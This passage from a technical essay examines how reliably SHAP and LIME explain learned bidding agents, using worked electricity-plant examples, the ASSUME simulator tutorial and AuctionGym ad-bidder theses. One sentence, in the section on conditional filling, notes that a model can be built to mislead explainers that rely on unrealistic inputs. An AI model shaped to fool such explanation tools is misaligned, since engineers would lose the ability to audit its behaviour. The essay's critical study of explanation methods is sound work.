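For example, if the first plant's flag stays on, its bid is 0.5c + 0.5p. If the forecasts in the training data are spread evenly from €45 to €145, each of the four bins is €25 wide. This evening's forecast of €100 is in the third bin, which averages €107.50. The averages of the other three bins have a mean of €90.83, which is €16.67 lower, so the coefficient is 0.5 × €16.67 = +€8.33.

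A forecast of €96 gets the same coefficient because it is in the same bin. A forecast of €94 is in the next bin down and gets −€8.33, so the explanation changes sign even though the bid changes by only €1. All forecasts between €95 and €120 get the same explanation, so if a learned policy jumped at €110, the explanation would not show it.

The number of bins matters just as much. With five bins instead of four, the forecast of €100 falls into the middle bin, which averages €95. The averages of the other four bins also have a mean of €95, so the coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this on a linear model that used all ten of its inputs. Moving from four bins to five pushed all ten coefficients close to zero. The package's built-in options include quartiles and deciles, which have no middle bin because they are even in number, but an engineer who supplies custom bins could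 easily run into this problem.

Binning doesn't make the default neighbourhood any smaller. With four bins per input, an average sample shares a bin with the real case on only a quarter of the inputs, yet it still has about half the weight of a perfect match. A very narrow kernel doesn't solve the problem either, because only samples in exactly the same bins as the case keep any weight as the width shrinks. That leaves nothing to compare them with, so all the coefficients go to zero. At widths in between, a coefficient can change sign when the width changes, as Garreau and von Luxburg observed for one input of a model trained on wine data. They had already proved in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), for a simplified version of LIME, that changing one setting can make an important input disappear from the explanation.

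### When SHAP and LIME disagree

In the example with evenly spread forecasts, four correct calculations give four different numbers for the same forecast of €100.

| Method | Result for the forecast | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, with all training hours as background | +€2.50 | the effect of a forecast €5 above average |
| LIME, binning off | +€14.43 | the effect of one standard deviation (€28.87) |
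| LIME, four bins | +€8.33 | hours in this bin against hours in the other three |
| LIME, five bins | €0 | hours in this bin against hours in the other four |

The second row is in standard deviations because the package rescales the inputs before it fits the line. The slope is 0.5 in every row. SHAP and LIME can even give results with opposite signs. At a forecast of €94, SHAP gives −€0.50 because the forecast is €1 below average, while LIME without bins still gives +€14.43 because a higher forecast would raise the bid.

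In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues called this kind of conflict the disagreement problem. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) reports that they found explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction, and that practitioners settle the matter with improvised rules of thumb. Some of these conflicts disappear once the numbers are in the same units and refer to the same comparison. For the rest, the engineer can test each number directly with a counterfactual run, raising the forecast by €1 to check a slope or setting it to its average for a rough check of SHAP's share.

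### Random seeds and rounded inputs

Two explanations of the same bid can also differ when both use the same method. Patel's experiment separates the effect of the random seed from the effect of a change in the data. Patel trained a random forest once to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then explained its output for 120 people using KernelSHAP and LIME, each with several seeds. Patel then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band and explained the outputs again, trying two kinds of bands with three, five or ten bands of each. Patel turned off LIME's own binning because it would have put the ages into bands from the start.

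Changing only the random seed typically moved the age attribution by 0.09 percent of the total size of all attributions for KernelSHAP and by 0.44 percent for LIME. LIME was about five times noisier, but both changes were small, and the three most important inputs usually stayed the same.

In all six versions, the age bands moved KernelSHAP's attribution by 2.4 to 59 times its seed noise. LIME's attribution moved by more than its own noise in only two versions, both with three bands. In the other four, someone comparing two LIME runs could not have told the effect of the bands from the effect of the seed.

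This doesn't make LIME the more reliable method. With three bands of equal width, the forest receives an age of 29 for everyone under 41, so some of the change in SHAP's attributions correctly reflects the changed input. SHAP's attributions must also change whenever their total changes, while LIME can absorb such a change in the constant term of its line. A straight line fitted across several bands also smooths over the steps between them. As Patel notes, the experiment cannot show how much each of these causes contributes to the difference between the methods.

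The usual checks on a model would have missed all this. The bands flipped at most 5.8 percent of the predictions and barely affected the model's accuracy. Yet for 45 to 94 percent of the people, depending on the bands, the change in SHAP's age attribution was larger than 95 percent of the seed-to-seed differences, even though the prediction stayed the same. LIME's measure of fit was also stable, with a median R² of about 0.54 throughout. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, so engineers could still have relied on a list of the top three, but not on a comparison of sizes. The study covers only one dataset, one altered input and one type of model, but the same thing could plausibly happen to a bidding agent if a data team started rounding its price forecasts to the nearest €10. Its bids might look normal in testing, but the sizes of its attributions would no longer be comparable with last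 month's.

### Small changes in the inputs

Price forecasts and cost estimates are never exact, so an explanation is of little use if it depends on differences of a few percent in them. In 2018, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed measuring this sensitivity by the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the inputs. The binned version of LIME does badly on this measure near the edge of a bin. In the example above, a €2 change in the forecast changes its coefficient by €16.67.

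Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose an index that gives more weight to the most important inputs:

index = 1 − (average weighted change in the attributions) / (weighted size of the original attributions).

The top input has a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and a negative score counts as zero. If the plant's SHAP shares change from €20, €12.50 and €7.50 to €19, €13.50 and €7.50, the score is 0.95. If the top two inputs swapped their original shares instead, the score would be 0.61.

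Văduva and colleagues added random noise of 3 percent to the numerical inputs of 100 cases, 20 times each. They did this for four types of tree model on data about phone customers, loan applicants and employees. The average index ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 for SHAP and from 0.52 to 0.83 for LIME, and SHAP scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The lower LIME scores are about what swapping the top two inputs would produce.

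The gap would probably be smaller for a typical bidding agent, because SHAP's values for a neural-network policy are usually estimates that also contain noise. LIME's scores include noise from its random seed unless every run uses the same seed.

A method can score well on average and still explain some individual cases very poorly. For one of the employee models, SHAP's index ranged from 0 to 0.89. This matters because an engineer usually wants to explain one particular bid. But a low score isn't always the method's fault, because the model itself may behave differently after a small change. For random forests, the index was closely correlated with how stable the predictions were (0.72), but the correlation was weaker for the other models (0.33 to 0.44).

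The score also depends on the measure. On a scale from 0 to 1, one type of model scored 0.92 on the new index but only 0.31 on a version of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure. The second score is lower because that measure uses the largest change, which a single unimportant input with unstable attributions can determine. The newer index suits an engineer who reads only the top few inputs, but the older one is safer if a program processes the whole list.

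### Retraining

A retrained agent has a new policy, so its explanations may change for good reason even if its bids look much the same. There is less evidence on retraining than on seeds or noise. Patel trained a second forest on the banded ages that was almost exactly as accurate as the first. The age attribution moved by a median of 2.0 percent of the total for SHAP and 0.7 percent for LIME, roughly twice as much as with five bands and the original forest. But the model and the data changed together, so these figures don't isolate the effect of retraining.

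Retraining can also affect how stable the explanations are. Văduva and colleagues retrained their models after adding synthetic examples of employees who had left, a common way to balance a dataset. For one model, SHAP's stability index fell from 0.94 to 0.70, while the model's accuracy rose slightly.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, trained three different types of model on the same data. For one person in a census dataset, the models' attributions had clearly opposite signs for half of the 12 inputs. Some of the conflict may come from the explanation methods, because each model had a different one, none of them SHAP or LIME. They suggest averaging the three explanations, which shrinks the contested attributions towards zero. The average could help someone who wants to know what the data support, but it wouldn't explain the model of a firm that runs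 only one of the three.

An engineer can check how retraining changed a bidding agent by running the old and new policies on the same saved inputs, with the same background cases and several seeds. If the bids differ as well as the explanations, the new explanation may be right for the new policy.

### Fixed seeds, more samples and better samples

Fixing the random seed is the easiest way to stop an explanation from changing, but the explanation can still be wrong. Suppose the plant that bids most when the forecast is €80 now has a forecast of €90, and the seed draws three equally weighted samples at €70, €90 and €95. The bids are €55, €55 and €52.50, which gives a slope of −0.07 on every run with that seed, though the true slope is −0.5. A second seed would probably have given a different slope and alerted the engineer to the problem.

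Drawing more samples removes this kind of error. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, but those values depend on the kernel width and the bins. In the earlier examples, the coefficients would converge to +0.43 for the agent with 37 irrelevant inputs and to 0 for the plant with five bins. Both values are wrong, and more samples would only make LIME produce them more consistently.

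Other methods therefore change where the samples come from. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes DLIME, which selects similar cases from the training data by a fixed procedure instead of drawing samples at random. LEMON draws its samples from a ball around the case instead of from the whole range. It still fits a straight line, but in tests by Shrestha and colleagues on five datasets and three types of model, its average error was 47 percent lower than LIME's. The test samples came from the same kind of ball, which may favour LEMON.

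Khadka and colleagues' own method, ABLE, looks for pairs of similar cases on either side of the point where a classifier changes its answer. It was the most faithful method for 16 of 18 neural networks and the most stable, or tied for most stable, for 12. ABLE explains choices between categories, so it can't be applied directly to a price. An engineer could still use it to explain the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the plant bid above €80.

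Altering inputs independently can also produce cases that would never occur, such as a scarce hour with a very low price forecast. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) avoid this for models that predict how a business process will end. They consider only sequences of events that the process could produce. On 22 datasets, their explanations were generally shorter and more stable than those of SHAP and LIME. Applying this method to a bidding agent would require a comparable simulator of its market.

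The straight line itself can be the problem too. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model is strongly curved even close to the case, no linear explanation may be faithful. Shrestha and colleagues replace the line with one that can bend at several points, and combine it with the ball-shaped sampling. This lowers the error by 65 percent compared with LIME. Such a curve can match the second plant's rule exactly:

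bid = 60 − 0.5 × max(0, p − 80) − 0.5 × max(0, 80 − p).

The method then combines the coefficients into one number per input, which can undo the benefit. Here a simple sum would be −1, which is not the slope on either side of €80. The two pieces are more useful to an engineer because they show that the bid rises with the forecast until the forecast reaches €80, then falls.

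## A simulated power plant with 38 inputs

The invented plants followed rules that anyone can check by hand. ASSUME's tutorial instead applies KernelSHAP to a rule that a neural network learned, with 38 inputs, many of which rise and fall together. *ASSUME* (Harder, Miskiw and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator as an open-source tool for research on electricity markets. Users build a market from power plants, storage units and consumers, choose how it clears, and give each participant a bidding strategy, either a fixed rule, such as offering at marginal cost, or a network that learns.

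### The plant and its training

The learning plant is a nuclear power station with a capacity of 5,000 megawatts. Every hour it observes:

- 12 forecasts of residual load (demand minus renewable generation), one for each of the next 12 hours
- 12 price forecasts for the same hours
- the market prices of the last 12 hours
- its own output in the previous hour
- its marginal cost.

A network called the actor turns these numbers into the two bid prices: an inflexible bid for the must-run power and a flexible bid for the rest. During training, a second network, the critic, scores the actor's bids, but the tutorial explains only the actor.

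Training lasts 15 episodes, and in the first three the plant bids at random. Every episode replays the same day, 1 January 2019, so training covers only 24 different hours. The tutorial saves the observations from training, uses 85 percent of them as background data and explains the bids for the other 15 percent. Each input's share therefore measures its contribution to the difference between a bid and the trained network's average bid over the background data, which can include hours whose recent prices came from random bidding.

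### The forecast seven hours ahead

The tutorial reports that all the SHAP values are very small and attributes this to the short training. The price forecast for seven hours ahead ranks first for both bids. A higher forecast raises the inflexible bid and lowers the flexible one.

The network's outputs are fractions of the plant's maximum bid of €100 per megawatt-hour, and the tutorial applies SHAP before converting them to euros. A share of 0.02 therefore looks negligible but means €2 per megawatt-hour. The tutorial also installs version 0.50.0 of the SHAP package and leaves KernelSHAP on its default settings, so the limit of ten inputs per explanation applies. An input may rank near the bottom because its effect is small in every hour, or because the software dropped it in most hours.

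The tutorial offers an economic explanation, which it labels as speculation. Under competition, the plant has to sell its must-run power at any price, but when supply is scarce that power is almost sure to sell, so the plant asks for more. Its flexible power can move the market price, so the plant bids high when forecasts are low, but its bid makes little difference when forecasts are high.

The story is coherent, but it is about scarcity in the hour for which the plant is bidding, while the top-ranked forecast is for a later hour. When the tutorial describes the flexible bid, it switches from the seven-hour forecast to the next-hour forecast. It also says that with longer training the next-hour forecast becomes important for both bids, which would fit the story better.

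The network may instead have barely learned anything. With only 24 hours to tell apart, a forecast for seven hours ahead also identifies the current hour, and a half-trained network might use any input that does so. Training the plant several times with different random seeds could test this by showing whether the same forecast ranks first each time. The tutorial warns that its description fits only the seed it sets at the start. Even reusing that seed may not reproduce the result, since ASSUME's *Release Notes* for version 0.6.0, from March 2026, describe simulations as repeatable by default but don't guarantee this for learned strategies on all hardware and software.

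### Misleading labels

Some of the names on the tutorial's plots don't match the inputs it describes.

| Label on the plot | Input according to the description |
|---|---|
| historical prices t+1 to t+12 | prices in the last 12 hours |
| total capacity t-1 | the plant's output in the previous hour |
| marginal costs t-1 | the plant's current marginal cost |

An engineer who sees "historical prices t+3" near the top of a ranking might think that future prices have leaked into the agent's inputs, which would be a serious bug. Even an engineer who guesses that the label refers to past prices can't tell whether t+1 is the latest hour or the oldest. "Total capacity" suggests a constant 5,000 megawatts, so a large share for it would look like an error, but the input is actually the plant's previous output, which is sensible for the agent to consider.

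SHAP can't detect mislabelled inputs. The policy receives a row of 38 numbers, and the software attaches the names by position. If someone swapped the names of the load and price forecasts, every share would still be correct for its column and the total would still match the bid. Engineers can check the names by changing one known quantity at its source, such as yesterday's last price, and seeing which column changes.

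Engineers could also wrongly conclude that the marginal cost doesn't affect the bids. If it stays the same all day, its share is zero, even for a plant that bids exactly its marginal cost.

### How the market power came to light

The tutorial's most striking finding is that the morning price rose to almost €100, from below €50 in an earlier tutorial without the learning plant. This finding came from a plot of market prices. The new tutorial concludes that the plant is exploiting market power, the ability to raise the price by asking for more.

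The comparison is confounded because the new scenario also keeps only 20 power plants to create scarcity. Fewer competitors could raise the price even if the learning plant offered its power at cost. A better test would run the same day with the same 20 plants twice, once with the learned policy and once with the plant bidding its marginal cost, a strategy that ASSUME already includes. Still, the price levels off close to €100, the most the learning plant may bid, as one would expect if its bid were setting the price.

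SHAP could not show whether the plant was bidding high, because it explains only how a bid differs from the plant's own average. If a plant bid €100 in every hour, all 38 shares would be zero, even if it were doubling the market price all day. The very small shares in the tutorial are consistent with a plant that bids high most of the time, but also with one that always bids low.

Later in the day demand exceeds supply, and the price jumps to €3,000, the most that buyers will pay. The learning plant can't bid above €100, so the market accepts any bid it makes and pays it the same price. Its bid therefore has no effect on its profit in those hours, and training does little to favor one bid over another. SHAP produces attributions for these bids too, and the summary plot doesn't distinguish them from the bids in the first nine hours.

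### Two forecasts that always agree

Many of the plant's inputs are correlated. Prices in neighbouring hours tend to be similar, and high residual load usually goes with high prices. These correlations make it harder to tell which input influenced a bid.

Suppose a plant observes two price forecasts, p7 for seven hours ahead and p8 for eight hours ahead, and the two are always equal. Its rule uses only the first:

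bid = 20 + 0.5 × p7.

Both forecasts are now €100, so the plant bids €70. On average, the forecasts are €60 and the plant bids €50, which leaves a €20 difference between the bids to explain.

The shares depend on how SHAP fills in a missing forecast. Independent filling, also called marginal or interventional, draws the forecast from the background data regardless of which inputs are present and what their values are. Conditional filling draws only values compatible with those inputs, so if p8 is €100, p7 must be €100 too.

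| Inputs with the current value | Average bid, independent filling (€) | Average bid, conditional filling (€) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 50 |
| p7 | 70 | 70 |
| p8 | 50 | 70 |
| both | 70 | 70 |

With independent filling, p7 adds €20 whether it comes first or second, and p8 never adds anything, so their shares are €20 and €0. With conditional filling, whichever forecast comes first adds the whole €20 and the other adds nothing, so each gets €10, even though the rule never uses p8.

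Like LIME's sampling, independent filling creates cases that never occur, here with one forecast at €100 and the other at, say, €40. A neural network isn't trained on such cases, so it could respond with almost any bid. In the tutorial, KernelSHAP can combine the load forecasts of a quiet night with the price forecasts of an evening when supply is scarce. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) gives other examples from electricity forecasting, such as a temperature of 30°C in winter or a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon.

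### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling, but their software used independent filling as an approximation because it was much easier to compute. In 2019 two groups drew opposite conclusions from this.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, sought to improve on KernelSHAP's approximation, which assumes that inputs are independent. They argue that inputs rarely are in practice, so KernelSHAP's explanations can be very wrong, even for a linear model. In one of their simulations with ten inputs, KernelSHAP's average error was 1.18, compared with 0.20 for their best method.

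Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the software was right and the definition was wrong. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. To find one input's effect, they set it to a value and leave the others as they would normally be, as in an experiment. We can infer something about p7 from a high p8, but setting p8 to a high value in the computer doesn't change p7. This argument doesn't require knowing what causes what in the real market. In their tests on linear models, independent filling came closer to the known contribution of each input.

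Both groups could show that their approach was more accurate because each measured error against its own target. Aas and colleagues used the exact conditional shares. Janzing and colleagues used each input's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which for a linear model is exactly the independent share. The experiments therefore can't show which target an engineer should choose.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, provide a test that doesn't assume either formula. They generated cases with 20 inputs that normally all agree, apart from some noise. In 1 percent of the cases, the first five inputs disagreed with the other 15. A model learned to spot these outliers perfectly, and a correct explanation should give the five largest shares to the first five inputs. Independent filling failed for a quarter of the outliers with very little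 noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional filling failed far less often. Independent filling mixes values from different cases, which creates new outliers, so the model was reacting to oddities that SHAP had introduced.

This is the best evidence for conditional filling, and it could apply to a bidding agent that responds to disagreement between its inputs, such as a high price forecast alongside a low load forecast. Frye and colleagues also point out that someone can build a model that misleads explainers that rely on unrealistic inputs.

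Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, since independent shares are true to the model and conditional shares are true to the data. Their first example is a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. They ranked each applicant's characteristics by their shares, then set the top ones to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the independent ranking, because the conditional one gave credit to characteristics that the model hardly used. In their second example, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional shares recovered more of the 40 because they also gave credit to genes that the model had not picked.

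Independent filling is usually better for debugging. For example, three plants could bid the same amount in every hour that can occur, because p7 and p8 are always equal.

| Rule | Independent shares of p7 and p8 (€) | Conditional shares (€) | Bid if the p8 feed fails and sends 0 (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 0.5 × p7 | 20 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 70 |
| 20 + 0.25 × p7 + 0.25 × p8 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 45 |
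| 20 − 0.5 × p7 + p8 | −20 and 40 | 10 and 10 | −30 |

The conditional shares are the same for all three plants, so an engineer can't tell from them that a failed feed would be harmless for the first plant and disastrous for the third. Faulty data often produce the unrealistic combinations of inputs that conditional filling avoids, and engineers need to know how the policy responds to them. Conditional shares are more useful to an analyst who wants to know which market information is associated with high bids, regardless of which column contains it.

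The third plant also shows how independent shares can mislead. Its bid rises when both forecasts rise together, but the −20 makes it look as if the plant bids less when prices are expected to rise. The bid would fall only if p7 rose alone, which never happens. The negative direction that the tutorial found for the flexible bid could have the same cause, because that bid's top-ranked forecast is one of 12 that tend to move together. Raising all 12 forecasts by €10 and running the policy again would show how the plant responds to higher prices in general.

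The choice matters more for some datasets than for others. *How do features act in an individual prediction* (2026) measured the agreement between the two rankings on a scale where 1 means identical. Agreement was about 0.8 for insurance data but only about 0.5 for Californian house prices, where latitude and longitude are strongly correlated. The paper keeps independent filling as its default and recommends reporting both when correlations are strong.

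### Grouping the hours

The simplest remedy is to treat correlated inputs as a single input. If p7 and p8 always enter the calculation together, the pair gets a share of €20 for all three plants, with either kind of filling. The engineer loses the breakdown by hour, which depended on the method.

The tutorial's 38 inputs fall into five natural groups: load forecasts, price forecasts, past prices, previous output and marginal cost. Five groups make only 32 coalitions, so the software can evaluate all of them. An engineer who wants to know whether the next hour's price forecast affects the plant's bids could put that forecast in its own group.

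Grouping saves even more time on larger models. Hertel and colleagues studied a forecasting model with 2,184 inputs, where one explanation with permutation sampling takes about 4.4 million model runs. Dividing the inputs into 13 groups reduces this to 26,000. The researchers also replaced each day of past load with a complete day from the training data, so the curve within that day stayed realistic.

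Correlation between groups remains a problem, because the load and price forecasts would be in separate groups and SHAP could still combine a night's load with an evening's prices. Calculating ordinary shares for each input and then adding them up by group doesn't solve this either. Aas and colleagues did this for a model of mortgage defaults, sorting its 28 inputs into 12 groups. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most according to their conditional method and lowered it most according to KernelSHAP.

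### Drawing plausible values

Conditional filling requires estimating which values tend to occur together. Aas and colleagues tried several methods. One assumes that the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution, which makes the calculation easy. Another uses real cases from the training data, weighting them by how closely they match the current case on the inputs that are present. The second method worked better when only a few inputs were present, and the first worked better when many were, so Aas and colleagues recommend combining the two. Frye and colleagues instead trained neural networks, either to generate the missing values or to estimate the average output directly.

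Most engineers will have to select conditional filling themselves. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent versions of widely used tools such as Tree SHAP default to independent filling, while the R package shapr offers many conditional estimators. Conditional filling need not make explanations less stable. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated explanations of models trained on diabetes data with different seeds. Two runs gave the same top three inputs 84 percent of the time with conditional filling and 77 percent with independent filling.

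Conditional filling would work badly for the tutorial's plant, because a single day has too few examples. Suppose any one of several forecasts is enough to identify the hour, and the hour determines the bid. Once one of these forecasts is present, the others add no information, so they all get equal shares of the credit regardless of which one the network uses, and engineers would learn nothing about the policy from the ranking. Simulating a year of varied days would help both the plant and the explanation.

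### Models that accept missing inputs

SHAP has to fill in absent inputs because most models can't run without them. SHAPformer, a model from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, can run with inputs missing. Hertel and colleagues developed it to forecast electricity load for each hour of the coming week. During training, they hide each day of past load, and each other group of inputs such as temperature or holidays, with a probability of 50 percent, so the model learns to forecast with whatever is left. To explain a forecast, they run the model on every combination of groups, leaving out the rest.

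AlphaGalileo's *Explainable AI for Energy Systems* reports that the study appeared in *Nature Communications*. Hannover Messe's *The Black Box gets a Window* (2026) reports that the team set out to forecast prices as well as load. On data from a German grid operator, SHAPformer took 0.6 seconds to produce an explanation, while permutation sampling on a similar model took about eight minutes. SHAPformer's forecast error was only 1 percent higher than that model's. The main drawback is training, which took up to ten times longer.

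Some models accept missing inputs without special training. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) explains two large pretrained forecasters by leaving out inputs. It divides past load into four periods, from the last day to everything older than four weeks, and adds three other inputs. One of the models took five seconds to run all 128 combinations of these seven inputs. The two forecasters were almost equally accurate but used correlated information differently. One relied on the holiday flag, which is also set on Sundays, to predict low Sunday demand, while the other mostly inferred the weekly pattern from past load.

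Hertel and colleagues argue that SHAPformer's explanations are true to both the model and the data. In a test on artificial data, its ranking of the inputs was close to the correct one, except that it underestimated the effect of the month. As they acknowledge, they calculated the correct answer assuming that shares should take correlations into account, so the test favours their approach.

The claim is reasonable if it refers to missing inputs. A plant trained this way would learn to use p8 whenever p7 was absent, so a share of €10 for each would describe something the model does. But the model might still rely on p7 alone whenever both were present. A wrong value in p8 would then have no effect on the bid, despite its €10 share.

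The approach also can't explain an existing policy, because the engineer would have to train a new one and explain that instead. SHAPformer makes forecasts rather than bids. Hertel and colleagues suggest that other kinds of model could learn to handle missing inputs in a similar way, but a bidding agent would have to learn this while also learning to bid. For a policy that is already running, it is more practical to start with grouped inputs and independent filling, then do counterfactual runs that change whole groups by realistic amounts.

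## Ad-auction bidders tested against known input weights

Engineers have no independent way to know why the simulated power plant bid as it did, so they can't tell whether the seven-hour forecast ranked first because the network relied on it or because KernelSHAP made a mistake. One way around this is to build a market in which some inputs matter more than others by design, train a bidder in it and check whether the explanation reflects the difference.

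Two master's students at the University of Edinburgh, with supervisors from Amazon, tested explanations of ad-auction bidders in 2023. Chen applied several SHAP estimators to learned bidders, and Jain (2023), in *Explaining the auction gym doubly robust bidding estimator*, compared SHAP with LIME. Their results are tentative because these are student theses and Chen trained each bidder only once. They are still useful because both report checks against a known answer, which ASSUME's tutorial doesn't have.

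### Planting the weights

Both students used AuctionGym, a simulator that Amazon has released to the public. Experiments in real auctions are expensive and academic researchers struggle to get suitable data, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon scientists win best-paper award for ad auction simulator*. In each simulated auction, a bidder observes some numbers that describe the advertising slot, picks an advertisement from its catalogue of 12 and makes a bid. The numbers are random draws with no real-world meaning. The chance that the advertisement leads to a conversion, such as a click, is

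σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …),

where the x's describe the slot, the θ's are fixed parameters of the advertisement, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The bidders are small neural networks. Both theses mainly study "doubly robust" bidders, which learn from a model of what each bid would earn, corrected by what past bids did earn.

In Chen's default setting, the bidder observes eight inputs and cannot see two others. Each visible input is a draw from a standard normal distribution, multiplied by a weight. The weights are −4, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. An input with a larger weight varies more, so it should have more influence on conversions and therefore on bids. Chen expected the sizes of the SHAP values to follow the sizes of the weights, at least roughly.

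The attributions matched the weights only roughly. The input with a weight of 8 ranked first and the one with a weight of 0 ranked last, but the input with a weight of −2 came second, ahead of those with weights of 4 and −4. With eight equal weights, the attributions were still unequal. This isn't necessarily an error, because an input's effect on conversions depends on θ as well as on its weight. In three runs where Chen varied the inputs' variances instead, the third input always ranked first, although its variance was never the highest. The weights are therefore only part of the correct answer built into the simulator. The rest is in the advertisements' parameters, which the simulator's operator can look up, but neither thesis compares them with the attributions.

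The zero-weight check tests almost nothing, because an input multiplied by zero is 0 in every auction. Like a marginal cost that never changes, it gets a SHAP share of zero even if the network would react strongly to any other value. Jain also doubled each input in turn and measured how much the bid changed, but doubling zero leaves it at zero, so the zero-weight input passed that test too.

### Exact values in less time than estimates

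Chen explained 200 bids with five estimators from the SHAP package and compared the results with those of the exact method, which evaluates every subset of inputs. The estimators include KernelSHAP, permutation sampling, a simpler random sampler, and a partition method that first assigns credit to groups of inputs.

| Estimator | Accuracy, 4 inputs | Time, 4 inputs | Accuracy, 8 inputs | Time, 8 inputs |
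|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 6 min | 100% | 1 h 13 min |
| Permutation | 99.02% | 4 h 22 min | 94.46% | 4 h 25 min |
| Kernel | 85.26% | 21 min | 87.58% | 7 h 4 min |
| Sampling | 84.15% | 18 min | 81.74% | 19 min |
| Partition | 95.15% | 7 min | 81.23% | 1 h 57 min |

Chen divides the gap between each estimated share and its exact value by the exact value, then averages these errors over all 1,600 shares (eight inputs for each of 200 bids). The reported accuracy is evidently 100 percent minus that average, so 87.58 percent means the estimates were off by about 12 percent of the exact value on average.

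This measure gives tiny shares too much influence. If the exact share is 0.1 cents and the estimate is 0.2 cents, the error is 100 percent, though the 0.1-cent difference wouldn't matter to an engineer. The formula also divides by zero for the zero-weight input, and the thesis doesn't explain how it handled this. Dividing the total error in a bid's shares by the total size of its exact shares would avoid both problems.

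With eight inputs, the exact method took about 22 seconds per bid, faster than both KernelSHAP and permutation sampling, so there was no reason to estimate. Each additional input doubles the number of coalitions, so at the same speed an agent with 15 inputs would need about 47 minutes per bid. That is too slow for a daily report but fine for investigating a single worrying bid. SHAP's documentation recommends the exact method for fewer than about 15 inputs that vary from the background, and grouping inputs can bring an agent with more inputs within that limit.

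With 16 inputs, Chen could not use the exact method, and KernelSHAP would have taken more than 40 hours for the 200 bids. Permutation sampling took less than five hours even with 40 inputs, because it uses a roughly fixed number of model runs and so tries fewer orderings of the inputs as their number grows. Its accuracy fell from 99 percent with four inputs to 94 percent with eight, and beyond eight Chen had no exact values to compare it with.

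### Why KernelSHAP scored so badly

KernelSHAP's low score is odd. With so few inputs, its default budget covers every coalition, so its values should match the exact ones apart from rounding. Its running times suggest that it did cover every coalition. The zero-weight input never varies, which leaves three inputs that matter in the smaller test and seven in the larger one. Excluding the empty and full coalitions, those inputs form 6 and 126 coalitions. The larger test therefore had 21 times as many coalitions, and it took 20 times as long.

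The most likely explanation, which the thesis doesn't consider, is that the two methods used different background data. SHAP's usual way of filling in absent inputs keeps at most 100 background cases unless the user raises the limit, according to its documentation. Chen supplied 800. If the limit applied to the exact method but not to KernelSHAP, the two methods compared the same bids against different sets of background cases.

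The times also fit this explanation. KernelSHAP took 9.9 times as long with 800 background cases as with 80, so it evidently used all of them. The exact method had the same coalitions to evaluate but took only a sixth as long. In the exact method's 1 hour and 13 minutes, KernelSHAP could process about 140 background cases. Some of the time saved may come from the order in which the exact method evaluates the coalitions, which can reduce the number of model runs, according to SHAP's *Exact explainer*. The bidder may have added noise too. Chen describes a bid as a random draw from the policy, and if the explained function made such draws, even two exact calculations would differ.

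If the background explanation is right, the accuracy figures don't show that permutation sampling is better than KernelSHAP. Permutation sampling probably used the same 100 cases as the exact method, so its score reflects only the error from sampling orders. KernelSHAP would have scored lower because it used more data, and its shares may have been better. Users could easily miss this because the package could shorten the background without notice. CloseChoice (2024), in *improve transparency concerning background samples*, proposed warning users whose background data exceed the limit.

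Chen also cut KernelSHAP's background from 800 cases to 80, which reduced the time from 7 hours to 43 minutes and lowered the accuracy by 25 points, to 62.11 percent. That drop is larger than the gap between any two estimators in the table. Summarising the 800 cases as 80 clusters took 56 minutes and gave 67.12 percent. If the exact baseline used only 100 cases, some of the measured loss is the baseline's own sampling error, and the smaller background may have reduced accuracy by less. Engineers who explain a handful of bids would probably do better to keep a large background and save time elsewhere.

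### Explaining a tree instead of the bidder

To avoid the computation needed to run SHAP on the bidders themselves, Jain collected 50,000 bids from each bidder, trained two simpler models (a decision tree and a random forest) to predict the bids from the inputs, and applied Tree SHAP to these surrogates. Jain ran LIME directly on the bidders.

The table shows how well the surrogates imitate the bidder in auctions with two participants, measured by R² on bids not used in training.

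| Inputs | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.940 | 0.979 |
| 8 | 0.654 | 0.835 |
| 12 | 0.383 | 0.669 |
| 16 | 0.395 | 0.632 |
| 20 | 0.324 | 0.563 |

With four inputs, both surrogates closely reproduce the bids. With 20, the decision tree accounts for only a third of the variation in them. The last two rows are not strictly comparable with the others, because some of the added inputs are yes-or-no values or come from a uniform distribution. In auctions with four participants, the fit is worse at four inputs (0.859 and 0.911), but it stops declining beyond 12 inputs.

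R² can make a weak surrogate look better than it is. The typical error, as a fraction of the bids' standard deviation, is √(1 − R²). For the tree with 12 inputs that is 0.79, so its typical error is only about a fifth smaller than that from guessing the average bid every time. The fit on the training data also doesn't show how well a surrogate predicts new bids. The forest with 12 inputs had an R² of 0.952 on its training bids but only 0.669 on new ones.

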